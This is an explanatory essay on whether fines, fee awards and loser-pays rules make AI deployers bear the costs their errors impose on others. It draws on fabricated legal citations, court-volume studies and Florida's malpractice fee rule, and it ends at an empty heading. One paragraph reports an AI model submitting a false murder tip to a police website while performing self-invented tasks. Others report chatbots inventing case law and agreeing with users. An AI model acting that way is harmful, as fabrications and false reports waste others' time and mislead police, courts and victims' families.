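# Can cost shifting make deployers bear the downstream costs of AI errors?

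## AI errors whose costs fall on someone else

Cost shifting is any legal rule that moves a loss from the person who suffered it to the person who caused it, such as damages after a car accident or an order to pay an opponent's legal fees. Lawyers, companies and private people now give much of their work to AI systems, and some of the mistakes harm people who never used those systems. Judges have started to respond with fines and fee awards, on the theory that people take more care to avoid mistakes they expect to pay for. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from court filings. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, counts law among the fields where language-model failures are best documented. False citations remain in court files, and anyone with a legal database can look them up.

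### One invented case

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury he blamed on a metal serving cart during a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca responded that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. His firm's research subscription gave only limited access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT. After prompts such as "show me more cases", the chatbot supplied several, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a nonexistent case for which it gave a volume and page number. The firm relied on that case in a brief it filed on 1 March 2023.

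Whatever time Schwartz saved by using ChatGPT, he created work for opposing counsel and two courts. Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*, dated 22 June 2023, describes that work. Avianca's lawyers searched for the cited decisions, failed to find most of them, and listed seven by name in their reply. Castel also searched, then ordered Schwartz's firm to produce copies of nine decisions. For *Varghese*, the firm sent an excerpt that ChatGPT had also written. Castel found that the docket number belonged to a different case, as did the volume and page, and that several of the decisions cited in the excerpt did not exist. The clerk of the federal appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the ruling was not authentic. The firm's lawyers admitted this on 25 May, and a hearing and a 34-page order followed.

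Even the order created work for Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases. Castel attached the fake opinion as an appendix, and both databases at first loaded its full text with live links to more fake cases. They had to remove the text within days, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, payable to the court. Avianca had not asked for its legal fees and received nothing, so the fine penalized those responsible without reducing Avianca's costs. The amount does not measure Avianca's loss, because Castel set it to deter a repeat and expressly not as compensation.

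*Mata* was the first such case to become widely known. The scholar Damien Charlotin's online database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists a few earlier incidents, including an appeal in Western Australia that a self-represented man lost in May 2023 after citing fictitious authorities. Demir reports that one public tracker now lists 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the matters, someone cited a real case for a point it does not support, which is harder to catch than citing a case that does not exist.

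Better models have not yet eliminated the problem. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model and looked up the more than 8,000 citations in the responses. Early GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of 2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a late 2025 model and the newest they tested. Demir tested newer models on a different task, in which they had to pick the holding for which a court had cited a case. In some items, Demir removed the right answer and added "none of these" as an option. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most cautious of the six chat-style models tested, still picked a wrong holding in 38% of those items. Demir tested mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models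 of 2026 may well do better.

Filers can still benefit from using AI. In *Yi-Sheng Fang, et al. v. Hechalou US LLC, et al* (2025), a small California firm that had filed false citations told the court that AI let it take on cases more efficiently for fee-sensitive clients, which is plausible. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, the court in *LeTennier* said that generative AI saves money and widens access to justice, but that opponents and judges may spend countless hours separating fact from fiction when nobody confirms its output. Those hours fall on people who don't share in the savings.

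### The parties and the rules

The law firm in *Mata* was the *deployer*, meaning the person or firm that uses an AI system's output in a way that affects others. A litigant without a lawyer who files a chatbot's draft is also a deployer, as is a company that runs a chatbot for its customers. The *developer* is the company that builds the model or the AI tool, here OpenAI. Avianca was a *third party*, meaning someone harmed by an AI error who neither used the system nor has a contract about it with its user or developer.

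Roberto Mata was the firm's client, so he was not a third party under this definition. The definition excludes clients for an economic reason. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, shows that customers who can perceive a risk will pay less for a risky product, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer even if no court intervenes. Customers who misjudge the risk get less protection from this. Avianca could not influence Mata's law firm in this way, because it did not choose the firm and could not bargain with it over how carefully it checked its citations.

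A party *internalizes* a loss when its own expected costs include the loss its conduct causes to others. When a citation turns out to be fake, the law firm that used it already bears its own wasted time and embarrassment, but it doesn't bear the cost of the hours its opponent spent on the citation unless a legal rule requires it to.

In the United States, the default is the *American rule*, under which each side pays its own lawyers whatever the result, so Avianca's search for *Varghese* was its own expense. Under the *English rule*, the loser also pays the winner's lawyers. A side that built its case on invented law would often lose and have to pay, but because payment depends on the outcome of the lawsuit, a side that cited a fake case and won on other grounds would still stand to collect its fees.

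A *sanction* is a penalty that a court imposes for a defective filing, regardless of who wins the case. The main federal source of sanctions is *Rule 11*. Under this rule, anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, certifies that its facts and law rest on a reasonable inquiry. Castel explains that a sanction under the rule may be no harsher than deterrence requires, and that a judge can use the rule to order payment of the opponent's fees only if the opponent has asked for sanctions.

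In accident law, someone who causes harm pays under *strict liability* however careful they were, but under *negligence* only if they took too little care. Rule 11 reads like a negligence rule because it requires reasonable inquiry, but it does not always work like one. Castel had raised the matter without a motion from Avianca, so the law of that circuit required a finding of bad faith, and sloppy research alone would not have been enough for sanctions.

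### When a deployer takes enough care

In Shavell's version of the standard model, someone spends an amount *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. More care lowers this probability, with diminishing returns. The total cost to everyone is *x + p(x)h*, and the efficient level of care is the *x* that minimizes this sum. Beyond that point, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

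A deployer that never pays for the harm bears only the *x* in that sum and, unless it has its own stake in the result, spends nothing on care. If the deployer is strictly liable for *h*, its private sum equals the social one, so it chooses the efficient *x* without anyone having to specify it. Negligence leads to the same level of care. The court sets the required care at the efficient level and makes a deployer that falls short pay *h*, so meeting the standard is the cheapest option. The court needs more information under negligence, because it has to determine how much care was efficient and how much the deployer took, while under strict liability it only has to measure the harm.

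Real payments are uncertain, so a deployer's incentive depends on the *expected* payment, which is the amount times the chance of having to pay it. The basic condition for cost shifting to work is that the expected payment equals the expected loss to others, because the deployer then takes efficient care. (Under negligence, the equality has to hold only for a careless deployer.) Deployers have too little reason to check for errors if the expected payment is well below the loss, while too high a payment leads to excessive checking and makes people give up useful work.

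### A worked example

Suppose a law firm drafts its briefs with AI. The figures here are illustrative, not estimates. If nobody checks the drafts, 5% of the briefs contain a fabrication. A check that costs the firm $150 per brief cuts this to 0.5%. Each faulty brief costs other people $10,000, counting the opponent's time and the court's.

| Per brief | No check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fabrication | 5% | 0.5% |
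| Expected loss to others | $500 | $50 |
| Cost of checking | $0 | $150 |
| Total | $500 | $200 |

The check costs $150 per brief and lowers the chance of a fabrication by 4.5 percentage points, which saves others $450 on average. It is therefore worth doing, with an average net benefit of $300.

The firm's own calculation looks different, because the $450 is other people's money. The firm gains from checking only through the payments it avoids. Call the chance that someone finds the error and that this leads to an order to pay the *payment probability*. Then the firm checks only if

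0.045 × payment probability × payment ≥ $150.

If every faulty brief led to an order for the full $10,000, checking would save the firm an expected $450 per brief, so it would check. If only one in ten did, checking would save it only $45, less than the check costs. The firm would then rationally skip the check, and each brief would impose an avoidable expected cost of $450 on others.

The threshold is an expected payment of about $3,333 per faulty brief, a third of the loss. The basic condition requires the payment to equal the loss, but a third is enough here because the example offers only a single yes-or-no check, which costs far less than the loss it prevents. A second check that cost $40 and removed the remaining 0.5% of errors would save others $50, so it would also be worth doing. But a firm that expected to pay only a third of the loss would save less than $17 from the second check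 and would not bother. Rules that make firms pay less than the full loss can still get them to take precautions that cost much less than the losses they prevent, but will not get them to take those that cost nearly as much.

Whether a firm bears the full cost of using AI also affects how often it uses it. After the $150 check, an AI-drafted brief still leaves others with an expected loss of $50, so its true extra cost is $200. A strictly liable firm bears the full $200. Under negligence, a firm that has done its check owes nothing more, so it bears only the $150 and will use AI even when the time saved is worth between $150 and $200. Shavell treats this as a general weakness of negligence, which controls how carefully people act but not how much they do. For legal drafting the distortion is probably small, since saving a lawyer even an hour is usually worth more than $200.

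The round figure of 5% is per brief, whereas Liu and colleagues measured rates per citation. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would contain at least one fake about 12% of the time at the best GPT-4o rate and about half the time at the GPT-5.1 rate. Errors probably cluster, which would lower both figures, but 5% still looks low for raw chatbot output. The round figure of $10,000 lies between the $4,837 that the opponents in *Fang* spent on answering false citations and the more than $55,000 in fees that a court ordered an Alabama lawyer to pay, as UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports.

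The $150 figure may be the most optimistic of the three. The *Fang* bill covered about ten hours, or about $480 an hour. At that rate, $150 buys roughly twenty minutes, which is enough to check whether a handful of cases exist but hardly enough to read them and see whether they support the argument. Software may reduce the time needed. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) finds that current models still have limits as citation checkers but could shorten a lawyer's review by separating easy citations from difficult ones.

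The example also leaves out the firm's own reasons to check. A fake citation can lose the motion and the client, and may put the lawyer's licence at risk. These reasons surely prevent many errors, and a firm that takes them seriously will check even without the threat of payment. But they did not stop the filers in the thousands of matters on the tracker.

### Where loss and payment come apart

The most obvious gap in cost shifting is that many errors are never found. UNC Law Library points out that the known cases are only those in which someone got caught and a court reported it. Opponents do not reliably catch errors. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, and the other side seems to have learned of the problem only from the court, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025). Polinsky and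 Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that a significant chance of escaping liability weakens deterrence, and that making those who are caught pay more can compensate for this.

Larger payments can also have a *chilling effect*, in which people give up lawful and worthwhile activity because they fear having to pay. Shavell shows that people tend to take more care than is efficient when courts may misjudge how careful they were, and that liability for harm they did not cause can drive them out of a useful activity. In court filings, this would heavily affect people without lawyers, who account for about 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database, by UNC Law Library's count. According to Liu and colleagues, courts have recognized that people without lawyers stand to gain the most from AI.

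Insurance can mean that someone other than the careless person pays. In *On Liability and Insurance*, Shavell (1982) found that insurance changes the incentive to take care, by an amount that depends on whether the insurer can observe the deployer's precautions and price the policy to match.

Finally, some deployers are *judgment-proof*, meaning they have too little money to pay what a court orders and therefore little reason to fear the order. A litigant with $2,000 to lose would save at most $90 in expected payments by spending $150 on the check, even if every fabrication were discovered.

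## Measuring the loss that others bear

The worked example assumed that a faulty brief costs other people $10,000. Before asking who should pay, anyone designing a real rule has to estimate that figure by listing who lost time or money and subtracting what they would have spent anyway.

Two kinds of loss need to be measured separately. The *error loss* is the loss from a particular mistake, such as the hours Avianca's lawyers spent looking for *Varghese*. The *volume loss* is the time and money spent reading and answering the extra documents that people file because AI has made drafting easy. Checking citations does not reduce the volume loss, which arises even if every citation is real. Unlike errors, the extra filings also have a benefit, because some make good claims that nobody would otherwise have brought.

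### One lawyer's errors, itemized

The largest award in the worked example's range was against Franklin Eaton, an Alabama lawyer whose clients were suing a condominium owners' association. On 15 July 2025, Eaton filed a response that cited nonexistent cases and misrepresented real ones. On 31 March 2026, Judge Terry Moorer ordered him to pay the association's lawyers $55,597 for the time they had spent on his misstatements of law. Six lawyers and paralegals billed 218.9 hours at rates from $110 to $359, averaging about $254 an hour. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026), a post on a legal blog, reproduces long excerpts from the order.

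Moorer limited the award to the work that the misstatements caused. Eaton had also taken about 12 days to present a part of the trial that he had expected to take two, and Moorer blamed Eaton's lack of preparation, but the award doesn't cover that delay. This is the right baseline for measuring the loss from an error, though it is hard to apply when a lawyer does several things badly at once.

The hours billed are more than twenty times the roughly ten that the opponents in *Fang* spent on false citations. Eaton's conduct after the errors were discovered probably explains much of the difference. Moorer twice ordered him to explain himself. Eaton came to the first hearing unprepared, repeatedly asked to postpone later ones, and never corrected all the errors. The cost of a fake citation therefore depends heavily on how quickly the filer admits to it, which a single average like $10,000 doesn't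 show.

The opponent's bill is only one line of the account:

| Who bore the cost | What they lost | Estimated value | Repaid by the award? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The association | 218.9 hours of legal work | $55,597 | Yes |
| The court | "A similar amount of time" | About $55,600 at the same hourly rate | No |
| The state bar and other judges | Time spent reviewing Eaton's conduct | Unknown | No |
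| People with other cases before the court | Possible delay | Unknown | No |

The second line comes from Moorer, who used the comparison to explain why 218.9 hours was reasonable. If the court's hours are worth as much as the defense's, the award repaid about half of the loss that can be valued in money. Even someone in Eaton's position who was certain to be caught would have faced only about half of that loss in fees. Moorer also publicly reprimanded Eaton and recommended that the state bar find him incompetent to practice. Those penalties may well deter him and others, but they don't compensate anyone for the loss.

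### What fee awards leave out

The defense's hourly rate is only a placeholder for the value of a court's time. A federal court with too much work cannot hire another judge the way a law firm can hire another lawyer, because only Congress can create judgeships. Each hour a judge spends on invented cases therefore leaves less time for real ones. The true cost is whatever the people in those real cases lose through delay or hurried attention, and it could be well above or below $254 an hour.

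Some sanctions orders take a lot of work to produce. The order in *Rivera v. Triad* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama issued on the same day as Moorer's order, is 162 pages long. The case also shows a loss to the client, Joel Rivera, who had sued in November 2024. The court found that his lawyer's conduct, which involved the use of AI, deserved sanctions. According to a separate post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the court awarded fees to the defendants and disqualified both the lawyer and his firm from the case. Sixteen months into his lawsuit, Rivera had to find a new lawyer, who would need time to learn the case, or go on without one.

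Rivera bore his loss as a client rather than a third party, and he may be able to sue his lawyer for malpractice. A full account of the social cost of AI errors would include clients' losses, but an account meant to set payments to opponents and courts should list them separately, because otherwise a lawyer might pay for the same loss twice.

Fee awards can understate or overstate even the opponent's own costs. Courts often grant less than the winner asks for. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, describes a case in which the firm Arnold & Porter sought more than $210,000 from a self-represented man and received about $66,000. The request covered time spent answering duplicative motions as well as looking up fake citations, so even the full amount would not have isolated the cost of the fake citations. The amount the court refused may have been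 a real loss, or it may have reflected unnecessary work, since an opponent who expects to be repaid has less reason to economize.

Hourly rates also affect the size of the loss. At the $480 an hour charged in *Fang*, the 218.9 hours in Eaton's case would have cost about $105,000. Moorer noted that the defense's rates were lower than others he had recently approved. A designer who wants to compare losses across courts should therefore collect the hours worked before the dollar amounts.

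Cases that produce awards are also unusual, because someone found the error and a judge thought it serious enough to order payment. Averaging the awards would probably overstate the cost of an ordinary fake citation that a lawyer withdraws the next day. But a tally of court-ordered fees would leave out what firms pay without waiting for an order. Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* reports that Gordon Rees paid more than $55,000 to reimburse the firms representing a hospital and its lender, days before a hearing on its false citations.

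Once lawyers know that any filing may contain fabrications, they have a reason to check every filing, including those that turn out to have no errors. Fee shifting cannot directly recover the cost of checking error-free filings, because a court has no error to sanction. Nobody seems to have measured this cost, and it would shrink only if errors became rare enough for lawyers to check less.

### More filings, even without errors

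The most extensive evidence on volume comes from Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. They analyzed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal 2005, excluding prisoners' cases, and matched them to 46 million entries from court dockets, which log each motion, response, order or hearing in a case.

For nearly two decades, about 11% of these cases involved someone without a lawyer, but the share reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025. Self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides did not fall, so chatbots do not seem to have simply replaced lawyers. Many of the additional cases may come from people who previously would not have sued.

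Each case also generates more docket entries. By the second quarter of 2025, the total number of entries that self-represented cases produced in their first 180 days was 158% above its earlier average in the typical court. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, which implies that the number of cases per court rose by about 87%. The 158% describes only the latest quarter that Shah and Levy could observe in full, and the average increase since late 2022 was 64%. Their docket data cover 54 of the 94 federal districts, but those 54 handle about 80% of self-represented cases. Entries per case also rose by 23% where the parties had lawyers.

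To look for AI-generated text directly, Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With samples this small, the last figure could be off by about five percentage points either way. The complaints came from an archive of documents uploaded by lawyers, journalists and researchers, which underrepresents people without lawyers. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, the true share is higher.

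A rough comparison suggests that the volume loss could easily be larger than the error loss. Shah and Levy's figures imply about 570,000 more entries a year in the first six months of self-represented cases. The tracker that Demir cites lists 1,264 matters from 2026, which would come to less than $13 million at $10,000 each. The extra volume would cost more than that if each additional entry cost other people $22, or about five minutes at the average rate in the Eaton bill. This comparison attributes the whole increase to AI and ignores errors that nobody found, so it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

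There are few estimates from practice. Strom quotes a lawyer for employers who estimates that defending against a self-represented plaintiff who uses AI costs 10% to 15% more than defending against a typical employment claim, because such plaintiffs demand larger settlements, file many motions and fight harder over evidence. Another defense lawyer received responses to her filings within an hour. Both lawyers work for the side that pays these costs, and the 10% to 15% figure combines the effect of AI with the effect of facing someone who has no lawyer.

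The extra work has not yet slowed the courts, by Shah and Levy's measures. Self-represented cases are as likely to end within 180 days as before the pandemic. Perhaps judges and clerks are working longer hours or giving each document less attention, or the extra entries may be mostly short and easy to handle. Each explanation implies a different loss, and we cannot tell them apart by counting docket entries.

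### Whether the extra cases are worth having

A volume loss is a net loss only if the extra filings cost more than they are worth. Shah and Levy find little sign that the average case has become weaker. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI tools arrived and 63% afterwards. The share that settled rose from 20% to 23%, and the number of settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some defendants may have settled just to get rid of a nuisance suit, but other settlements presumably compensated people with sound claims.

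*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) is less encouraging about the filings that look AI-written. Cohen-Sasson found a similar rise in self-representation across about 2.8 million cases, then examined 12,842 complaints that people without lawyers filed in two large categories, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. Nobody had recorded who used AI, so Cohen-Sasson scored each complaint on three features that earlier research links to AI prose: even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and certain words that chatbots overuse. Among complaints not written on a court's standard form, the share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points from its level before ChatGPT.

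The high-scoring complaints looked more professional but did worse. They contained a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4 in the others. In a 5,000-word complaint, that is about eight more citations for somebody to look up. Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the high-scoring complaints and 53.6% of the rest. High-scoring complaints were also more likely to fail before the defendant filed an answer (47.8% against 39.0%). An early dismissal spares the defendant a long lawsuit, but the court still has to read the complaint, and the defendant may already have paid a lawyer to seek the dismissal.

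These results are consistent with Shah and Levy's stable averages. High-scoring complaints made up about a sixth of the finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison, so a gap of 7.5 points among them would raise the overall dismissal rate by little more than one point. The gap may change as slower cases finish, and it doesn't show that using AI makes a complaint worse. Easier drafting may instead lead people to file weak claims they would once have dropped, and Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots may encourage this by agreeing with their users.

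Two of Cohen-Sasson's other findings are relevant to who could be made to pay. About 27% of the high-scoring complaints came from people whose filing fee was waived because they could not afford it, a share not clearly different from that of other filers. And 79% came from plaintiffs who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70% of the other complaints. Most people who filed high-scoring complaints therefore would not have learned from a sanction in an earlier case of their own.

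### Did AI cause the increase?

The timing strongly suggests that AI played a part, but none of these studies proves it. ChatGPT became available to everyone in the country at once, so Shah and Levy had no unaffected courts for comparison. They could only compare the years after 2022 with the years before, and they expressly do not claim a causal effect. Anything else that changed in those years, such as funding for legal aid, could have contributed. Finding AI text in a complaint doesn't prove that AI caused the lawsuit either, because the plaintiff might have written and filed one without AI.

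Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, come closer to a control group. They compared ordinary civil cases with petitions from prisoners, who presumably have little access to chatbots, in the same 89 federal districts. A higher filing fee or a backlog in a district would affect both groups, so the comparison would cancel it out. Relative to prisoners, self-representation in ordinary cases was higher than in fiscal 2022 by 0.3 percentage points in 2023, 1.5 points in 2024 and 6.6 points in 2025. This pattern resembles the growth in ChatGPT use.

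The differences between types of case support the same conclusion. Self-representation rose most where plaintiffs have to write a complaint from scratch, for instance from 26% to 38% in civil rights cases. It barely changed in intellectual property cases. Filings did not increase in California small-claims courts, where the pleading is a one-page form and lawyers are not allowed to appear.

But prisoners are an imperfect comparison. The gap between the two groups had already been drifting before 2022, and correcting for this lowers the 2025 estimate from 6.6 to 5.7 points. The comparison also cannot remove events that affected only people outside prison. Zhang and colleagues point to a surge of petitions from immigration detainees in 2025, which followed a change in enforcement policy and had nothing to do with technology. By a rough calculation from their tables, immigration cases could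 account for 2,000 to 3,000 of about 19,000 additional self-represented cases, so they would not explain most of the rise. (The three authors work for a company that produces legal-AI benchmarks, which they disclose. The court results do not depend on those benchmarks.)

AI is probably responsible for a good part of the increase, since other explanations don't easily account for why it is largest where drafting is hardest. That may justify more money for the courts, but to charge anyone for the increase, a court would need to know that a particular lawsuit would not exist without AI, and no text detector can establish that. Losses from errors are much easier to assign, because a fabricated citation has an identifiable filer and the hours spent on it appear in time records.

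### Costs outside the courts

The same two accounts apply wherever people have to read what strangers send them. In February 2023, the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received five times its usual number of submissions, many of them AI-written, and temporarily closed to new ones. Shah and Levy use the episode to introduce their study. The loss came almost entirely from volume, since a dull story contains no error that anyone could sanction. The editors bore part of it in reading time, and human writers bore the rest when they could not submit their work. Federal courts generally can't close to new cases in this way because they have to hear the ones people bring.

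Volunteers who maintain open-source software can lose time when people send them mistaken AI-written bug reports. A maintainer has to investigate a reported security flaw before dismissing it, because a real flaw could harm everyone who uses the program. The sender spends a few minutes, perhaps hoping for a reward, while the maintainer may spend hours without pay. Unlike a defendant's lawyers, volunteers rarely keep time records, so a rule that repaid only documented costs would give them little.

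On 18 July 2026, an AI model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anthropic was both the developer and the deployer. The website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, almost twelve weeks later. They then searched their records to find it.

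The police bore the loss from that search, probably a few hours of staff time. If the tip had looked more credible, detectives might have spent days on it, and the victim's family might have had false hope. A rule that charged Anthropic for the actual loss would have charged it very little for a fairly serious mistake. That isn't necessarily a flaw if the same rule charges the full amount when the harm is large. But someone first has to discover a large loss and put a price on it, and a family's distress is hard to price.

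## What loser-pays rules did to lawsuits

Under a loser-pays rule, everyone who loses pays, so nobody has to work out which lawsuits exist because of AI. Most countries have some version of this rule, known as the English rule, and American reformers have long argued that it would discourage weak suits in the United States too. They are largely right in theory, but the evidence is much less clear and comes from a few places that adopted or changed such a rule.

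### When a suit is worth filing

Shavell (1981), in *Suit and Settlement Vs. Trial*, analyzed the decision to sue under four ways of dividing legal costs. Helland and Yoon (2014), in *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*, give a compact version. A plaintiff has a chance *p* of winning an award *J*. Taking the case to trial costs the plaintiff *Cp* and the defendant *Cd*. Under the American rule the plaintiff pays *Cp* whatever happens, so the suit is worth

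*pJ − Cp*.

Under the English rule, a plaintiff who wins keeps the whole award and pays no costs, while a plaintiff who loses pays both sides' costs. The suit is then worth

*pJ − (1 − p)(Cp + Cd)*.

The English value minus the American value is *p(Cp + Cd) − Cd*. So the English rule lowers the value of a suit when *p* is below *Cd/(Cp + Cd)*, and raises it when *p* is above that ratio. (Helland and Yoon reverse this inequality in one line of their paper, but their conclusions follow from the correct version.)

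If the award is $100,000 and a trial costs the plaintiff $30,000 and the defendant $50,000, the dividing line is 62.5%. The last row of the table shows what happens if AI cuts the plaintiff's costs to $1,000.

| Chance of winning | Plaintiff's own costs | Value under the American rule | Value under the English rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $30,000 | $50,000 | $64,000 |
| 40% | $30,000 | $10,000 | −$8,000 |
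| 5% | $1,000 | $4,000 | −$43,450 |

A claim can lose value and still be worth filing. Plaintiffs who have to spend $30,000 need more than a 30% chance of winning under the American rule and more than a 44% chance under the English rule, so switching to the English rule removes only the claims with chances between those two figures. The English rule takes the most value from the claims that are most likely to fail, whereas a flat filing fee, like the one British employment tribunals once charged, takes the same amount from every claim.

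Cheap drafting makes the choice of rule matter much more. If the plaintiff's costs are $1,000, a suit is worthwhile with only a 1% chance of winning under the American rule, but still requires about a 34% chance under the English rule. This is a good theoretical reason to consider making losers pay in order to keep out very weak AI-drafted claims.

But cheap drafting also removes one attraction of the English rule, its reward for strong claims, because a plaintiff who has spent almost nothing has almost no costs to recover. With costs of $1,000, the chance of success above which the English rule makes a claim more valuable rises from 62.5% to 98%, so the rule lowers the value of nearly every claim. A claim with an 80% chance of success would be worth $79,000 under the American rule and $69,800 under the English rule. It would still be well worth filing, at least for a plaintiff who could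 bear a one-in-five chance of owing the other side $50,000.

These figures assume that plaintiffs know their chances of winning, care only about the average outcome and ignore the value of their own time. They also assume that plaintiffs can pay what they owe, which many self-represented people cannot.

### The effect on settlements

Under the American rule, a claim with a 5% chance of success would rarely go to trial, because the defendant has good reason to settle. The defendant expects a trial to cost $55,000, which is $50,000 in legal costs plus 5% of the $100,000 award. The plaintiff would accept anything over $4,000, so if they split the difference, they settle for $29,500. Under the English rule, the plaintiff would expect to lose $43,450 at trial, so the defendant can safely refuse to pay anything.

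*Greater Justice, Lower Cost* (Gryphon 2008), which argues for a loser-pays rule, describes a real case of this kind. Roy Pearson, an administrative judge in Washington, represented himself in a $54 million suit against his dry cleaners, Jin and Soo Chung, over a lost pair of trousers. The Chungs' lawyer thought the claim baseless but advised them to offer $12,000 because defending the case would cost more. Pearson refused and lost at trial, but the Chungs' legal fees came to almost $100,000. Pearson could draft his own court papers cheaply, and chatbots now let many other people do the same.

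The English rule can make settlement harder, however, when both sides think they have a good case. Suppose the costs are the same as before, but the plaintiff sees an 80% chance of winning while the defendant thinks the plaintiff's chance is only 30%. Under the American rule, the plaintiff would accept as little as $50,000 and the defendant would pay up to $80,000, so they could settle. Under the English rule, the plaintiff would want at least $64,000 and the defendant would pay at most $54,000, so they go to trial, each expecting the other to pay the costs.

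The same expectation encourages both sides to spend more. For a plaintiff with an 80% chance of winning, an extra dollar of legal work costs only 20 cents on average under the English rule. But the rule also makes trials riskier, so people who dislike risk may settle. We therefore cannot determine from theory whether the rule reduces the total cost of litigation, even if it does keep out weak claims.

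### Florida's doctors try the English rule

In 1980 Florida adopted the English rule for medical malpractice suits, with the support of the state's doctors. The rule applied to injuries from July 1980 until the state repealed it in October 1985, by which time the doctors wanted it gone. According to Helland and Yoon, the Florida Medical Association complained that legal spending had risen dramatically, and cited a 1983 case that left a doctor owing several million dollars for the plaintiff's lawyers. Doctors had presumably expected to collect fees from patients who lost, but they could not collect from patients with no money, and they usually had enough money to pay when they lost themselves.

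Florida required malpractice insurers to report every claim they closed, which gave researchers thousands of cases to compare. Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, found that under the English rule plaintiffs won more of their trials, received larger jury awards and got more in settlements. They concluded that the claims that reached the choice between settlement and trial were stronger. In a 1990 paper, they had reported that plaintiffs dropped more of their claims under the English rule, which would fit that explanation.

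Helland and Yoon reexamined the Florida records using data from a longer period and agreed with only part of the earlier findings. The table shows their figures next to the earlier ones, as quoted in their paper.

| | Hughes and Snyder: American rule | Hughes and Snyder: English rule | Helland and Yoon: American rule | Helland and Yoon: English rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims dropped | 43.5% | 53.9% | 35.7% | 32.9% |
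| Remaining claims settled | 81.1% | 87.6% | 79.5% | 74.2% |
| Trials won by the plaintiff | 11.4% | 21.6% | 17.1% | 25.2% |

The two pairs of researchers found opposite effects on dropped claims and settlements. Helland and Yoon looked only at claims that had reached a court, and they counted judges' rulings without a trial as trials when calculating the settlement rate. Those choices explain some of the gap between the two studies' rates, but not why the effects went in opposite directions. When they added claims that had never reached a court and used dates closer to those of the earlier work, they still found that plaintiffs dropped fewer claims under the English rule (49.6% against 57.7%). Gryphon's main evidence from Florida is the rise in dropped claims from 44% to 54%, which is the result that Helland and Yoon could not reproduce.

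Both pairs of researchers found that plaintiffs did better at trial under the English rule, but this is hard to interpret because we see jury awards only in cases that reach a jury. If the rule changes which cases settle, average awards can change even if plaintiffs bring the same claims as before. Hughes and Snyder corrected for this with a statistical model that depends on strong assumptions about how cases come to settle.

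Helland and Yoon instead calculated how large the distortion could be. They assumed that every case that would go to trial under the American rule would also go to trial under the English rule, and they estimated that about 20% of trials under the English rule were additional ones. Nobody can tell which trials those were, so they compared awards under the two rules twice. The first comparison left out the highest 20% of awards under the English rule, on the assumption that they came from the added trials. This is the worst case for the theory that claims got better. The second left out the lowest 20% instead, which is the best case.

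The median award rose from about $225,000 under the American rule to between $335,000 and $685,000 under the English rule, in 2011 dollars. The average award could have risen or fallen, because it was $570,000 under the American rule and between $421,000 and $1,166,000 under the English rule. Average settlements rose by at least $53,000 when Helland and Yoon assumed that the rule had no effect on dropped claims, but that result did not hold when they relaxed the assumption. They found no clear change in what defendants spent, whereas Hughes and Snyder had found a significant increase.

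The increase in the median award is the best evidence from Florida that the English rule improved the mix of claims. This inference assumes that the rule never made anyone settle a case they would otherwise have taken to trial. Plaintiffs who feared a large bill might have settled for that reason, and the higher settlement rate in the 1990 paper suggests that some did. The insurers' files also have no information on patients who never made a claim, so neither pair of researchers could measure how many suits the rule deterred, or how many of those were sound.

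The timing of the suits suggests that many plaintiffs' lawyers came to like the rule. Filings by patients injured in 1984 jumped in August and September 1985, just before the rule ended, as if their lawyers were hurrying to file under it. There had been a smaller rush just before the rule began in 1980, apparently to avoid it. Helland and Yoon left out cases from around both dates because plaintiffs who could choose their rule would have biased the comparison.

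### Alaska's partial version

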